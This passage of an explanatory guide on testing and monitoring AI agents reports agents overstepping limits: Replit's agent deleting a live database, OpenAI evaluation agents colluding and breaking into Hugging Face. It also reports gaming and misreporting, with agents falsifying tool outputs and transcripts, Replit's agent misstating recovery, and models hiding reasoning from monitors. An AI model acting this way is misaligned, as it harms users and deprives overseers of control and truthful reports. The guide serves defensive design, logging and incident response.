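The company's 300 cases would limit the attack success rate to about 1% only if they were independent. They cover ten attacker's goals, and an agent that resists a sentence in one invoice will probably resist the same sentence in the other 29. In the worst case, the test provides no more evidence about a new kind of attack than ten independent trials would, and ten trials without a successful attack are still consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. The company would learn more from adding 20 new kinds of attack than from running the old ones again.

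Small changes are hard to measure too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 2,300 tests of each version. Few companies will run that many for every release. A company can run the fixed checks of credentials, recipients and sandbox limits every time, and use a few hundred model-dependent tests to look for large changes.

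### Tests without an attacker

An agent can also overstep its limits even when none of the documents it reads is malicious. Anthropic tests for this in a deliberately weakened sandbox that lets the model reach credentials or files outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used this access in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

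That is a large improvement, but 3.1% would still be 31 cases in 1,000. The figure doesn't predict how often an agent oversteps in everyday work, because the scenarios make overstepping unusually easy. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. The model did this to finish the user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

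Some tests have produced far higher rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an evaluation in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the simulation and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 10% to 36%. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

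An invoice agent has a much tamer job, but it can meet an obstacle and find a shortcut. The company can set up such situations on the test machine:

| Obstacle | Forbidden shortcut | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and the ledger differ by £48 | Change a figure until they match | Report the difference |
| No purchase has the order number on the invoice | Use a similar order | Ask the clerk |
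| The agent's credential has expired | Use a decoy credential that belongs to the manager | Stop and report it |
| The email tool refuses an address | Try to send the message another way | Leave the message for the clerk |
| The step limit ends the job after 15 of 20 invoices | Report that all 20 are finished | List the five that remain |

The tester should count blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If the agent tries to use the manager's credential in 5 of 100 runs and the harness stops it each time, no harm results, but the company learns that removing that check would be dangerous.

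### When the model suspects a test

Models often notice signs that a situation is artificial. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

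Counting the suspicions a model writes down doesn't show how often it has them, because it may not write them all down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A model that infers it may be under test could bias the results in either direction. It may follow the rules more carefully than it would in real use. If it treats nothing in the test as real, it may take risks that it would otherwise avoid, which is a particular danger if the test machine turns out to have a live connection.

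The company can make its tests harder to recognise by using copies of old invoices with the names and account numbers changed, writing decoys that look like its own files, and keeping the same rules and tool descriptions as in daily use. After launch, it can compare the test logs with the logs from daily use. If the harness blocks 1 call in 1,000 during tests and 1 in 100 at work, the tests have missed some of the agent's behaviour.

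A read-only credential blocks writes whether or not the model detects signs of a test, so the company can trust that limit more than any number of test runs in which the agent behaved well.

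## Learning from failures in use

A company's tests cover only the failures its builders thought of. Incidents elsewhere can add cases they missed, and three well-documented ones had different origins. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went far beyond their task in a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. In October 2026, thieves used an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as a step in stealing about $6.3 billion.

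| | Replit | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the harm | A mistaken action | Agents that pursued their task beyond its limits | An outside attacker |
| What the agent or tool could reach | Live data, from a development project | A software store that many agents shared, and through it the internet | Computers of two engineers who worked on wallets |
| What set it off | Unclear | Tasks with no solution | Malware from a fake job interview |
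| Limit that was missing or failed | Separation of development and live data | Network isolation, and a decision to stop after early alerts | Access controls on the tool and on engineers' credentials |
| What was lost | Records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, later recovered | Private code, credentials and some internal data | About $6.34 billion, of which about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted by 3 November |
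| What changed | Separate databases | Stronger sandboxes, new credentials, faster alerts | New devices and credentials, and a rebuilt AI tool |

### A deleted database at Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app for business contacts with Replit's agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code after nine days of work and later found the contacts gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent also made up data.

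The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model, because the agent could still delete live data. If the freeze had also removed the agent's write access, the deletion would have failed.

According to Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". The remedy is to give the development project its own database and no credential for the production one. Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically.

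The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, but Replit had backups. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

The agent's account of the cause deserves no more trust, so an investigator needs a record of the commands it ran. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part", and Tom's Hardware quotes a similar confession in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

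### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and use security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but they all installed software from a shared store, Artifactory. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

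According to OpenAI's incident report, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave messages for each other in the shared store.

OpenAI invited two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their task. Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's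 datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that a cheat would pass. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. If Wijk and colleagues are right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the main incentive.

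OpenAI had warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue |
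| 5 July | The shared store had failed, and responders found an unauthorised account and plug-ins in it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential and resumed evaluations on 7 July |

The rebuild closed the flaws that responders knew about, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's on 20 July, when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

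OpenAI says that Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, and that its production harness and system prompt can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. Both results come from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and the outside researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover safeguards. One percent of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

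### The dispute over AI in the Binance theft

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's own report. In June, a wallet engineer downloaded a malicious copy of a developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware.

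On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two colleagues. One of those computers held a credential for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used the credential to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

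After the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is "making hacking so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He also put the number of crypto hacks at three or four a day (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how many involved AI. Kwang-Wook Lee (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean site iNews24 before Binance published its report, thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, though nobody had confirmed it.

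The security executive Ori Segal disagrees, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's preliminary report doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

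Segal's view fits the published sequence of events better, because thieves used fake interviews, malware and stolen credentials long before language models. The attackers may still have used AI to write the malware or invent the fake company, which would leave little evidence. The internal tool's importance is also uncertain, because press accounts of the report don't explain what it could do or whether the attackers could have reached the two computers without it. Whichever view is right, any agent that can act on other people's computers needs the same protection as an administrator's account.

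### Design features that recur

All three cases involved more access than the work required. Replit's agent could change live data from within a development project, OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the software store, and a Binance engineer's computer held a credential that led to the wallets.

Permitted services also provided a way around a boundary at OpenAI and Binance, as an approved Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. At OpenAI, the software store let isolated agents communicate and reach the internet. At Binance, the AI tool connected one engineer's computer to two others. When setting an agent's boundaries, a builder should therefore consider every service the agent can contact and what each of those services can contact in turn.

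Both Binance and OpenAI had also responded to an earlier intrusion and repaired what they found. But the attackers still knew the roles of Binance's engineers, which no repair could change, and OpenAI's rebuilt store had further flaws.

Tighter limits on access help whatever the source of the harm, but other remedies work only for some sources. A backup can restore files deleted by mistake but can't recover stolen money. Giving an agent an accepted way to report that a task is impossible reduces its reason to cheat but doesn't stop a thief. The source can also differ between the organizations involved. OpenAI had to deal with overreach by its own agents, while Hugging Face had to defend itself in the usual way against an outside attack.

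### What three cases can't show about frequency

As with the user reports of damaged files, nobody knows how many other jobs ended without trouble. Failures are also more likely to be publicised when the losses are large or the company discloses them. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

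The OpenAI incident does allow a rough estimate of the rate within the evaluations. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in them, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of the total. But these agents had reduced safeguards, and many had impossible tasks. They also influenced each other, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it. The attack's 700 participants are therefore closer to one failure that spread than to 700 independent failures.

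A company can measure its own rate if it logs every job, including the uneventful ones.

### What to log

Lee recommends recording what an agent read, which functions it ran and who approved important actions. For the invoice agent, the log could contain:

| Event | What to record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Job starts | The request, and the versions of the model, harness, tools and rules | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? |
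| Agent reads a file or ledger entry | The source, the time and a hash of the content | Which PDF contained the false account number? |
| Agent makes a tool call | The arguments the model wrote, those the harness used, and the result | Did the agent send the email that it reported? |
| Harness blocks a call | The call and the rule that blocked it | Does the agent keep trying to get past a limit? |
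| Person answers a request | The exact text on the screen, the answer and the person's name | What did the clerk agree to? |
| Service accepts a credential | The account and operation, from the service's own log | Did anyone use the credential outside a job? |
| Memory, settings or schedule changes | The old and new versions | Could the problem return next week? |
| Sub-agent starts | Its parent job, tools and credentials | Which other jobs have to stop? |

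A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file's contents. It identifies a PDF without storing another copy of the supplier's details. Lee also advises companies to keep unnecessary personal data and trade secrets out of these logs, and to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them. The harness should remove credentials before it writes an entry, because a log that contains them is worth stealing.

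Someone also has to respond to the log. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. After the break-in, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Keeping the log beyond the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can hide a failure, even if it is only trying to raise its score. At least 20% of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, mostly to fool the automatic scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained tool outputs that agents had falsified. The cases found were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

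OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two reports may describe different records, and neither resolves the difference.

The company has to prevent changes to old entries as well as false new ones. Controlled tests have already shown that a malicious skill can overwrite a log stored as an ordinary file. The harness should send each entry immediately to another machine, with a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. The log can also chain its entries together with hashes:

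$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, the two bars mean that they are joined, and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 40, its hash and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so another system should keep a copy of the latest hash.

A chain doesn't detect a result that was already false when it was logged. OpenAI's agents had tampered with the software that ran their commands, so even a perfectly protected log could have stored a false output. Records from other systems can reveal such errors. If the harness recorded 14 emails and the mail server sent 15, somebody should investigate the email missing from the harness's record.

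### Stopping jobs and revoking credentials

The company should write the shutdown procedure before it needs one:

```
on a serious alert:
    block new jobs, including scheduled ones
    pause running jobs and all their sub-agents
    revoke the agent's credentials at each service
    close the sandboxes' network connections
    copy logs, files and memory to another machine
    end the paused jobs
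    search for accounts, keys and schedules the agent created
```

If the harness can't pause a job reliably, it should end the job at once and accept the loss of some evidence.

An attack can get much worse if the response is delayed by a few hours. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The agents had read 956 stored secrets by 14:43 and gained full control of a host computer by 15:59. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37.

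OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models' written reasoning detects serious misbehaviour. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On that schedule, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, before either of those steps. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

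The person on call needs the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager. Stopping the invoice agent unnecessarily delays a few queries, so the company can set a low threshold for stopping it.

The company has to revoke keys at the ledger and the mail server, because deleting a key from the harness doesn't disable copies of it. It also has to replace anything that can issue new credentials. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used it to make themselves administrators again.

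A cap on spending limits the loss while people respond. If the agent can pay at most $r$ pounds an hour and the company takes $T$ hours to revoke its credential, then

$$\text{maximum loss}=rT$$

With a cap of £2,000 an hour and a response time of three hours, the company can lose at most £6,000. The bank or accounting system should enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls the harness could remove a cap set there. At Binance, four minutes was too short for a person to realistically step in.

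### Restoring state

Restoring a system can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Replit's rollback, for example, also reverses the AI's conversation context, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. The company should export the conversation and logs before it restores anything.

The backup has to predate the first harmful change, which may have happened long before anyone discovered it. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store on 26 June, and responders found the compromise on 5 July. A backup from 4 July would have restored the agents' access along with the data. If a false note entered the invoice agent's memory three weeks ago, yesterday's backup still contains it.

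Other people use the ledger, so rolling it back to last month would also remove legitimate work. The company should instead correct the agent's entries individually. For emails and payments, a clerk has to contact the suppliers and banks identified in the log. The company should restart the agent only after fixing the cause and issuing new credentials.

The finance team should practise a restore on a test machine before it needs one. Lemkin might have ignored the agent's false statement about the deleted data if he had been familiar with the rollback.

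### Turning an incident into a test

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on the recorded actions from the incident to check whether it would have flagged them.

A smaller company can do the same. Suppose the invoice agent mentions one supplier's discount in an email to another. The team saves the documents, memory, settings and software versions from that job, and replaces the real names, prices and credentials with decoys. The forbidden outcome is an email to one supplier that contains the other's decoy price.

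The team first runs the test on the unchanged agent. If the leak never recurs, the test probably lacks whatever caused it, such as an old note in memory. Once the test reproduces the leak, the team fixes the cause and runs the test again.

One version of the test should leave out the model and send the harmful tool call straight to the harness, which must refuse it every time. Another should run the whole agent repeatedly with different suppliers, wording and file order, to check that the fix works beyond the original case. If the leak appeared in 4 of 20 runs before the fix and in none of 20 afterwards, the true leak rate after the fix could still be as high as 14%.

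The company then adds both versions to the tests it runs before every update. The team can also use the same case for a drill by triggering the alert on the test machine without warning and measuring the time until the ledger rejects the agent's credential.
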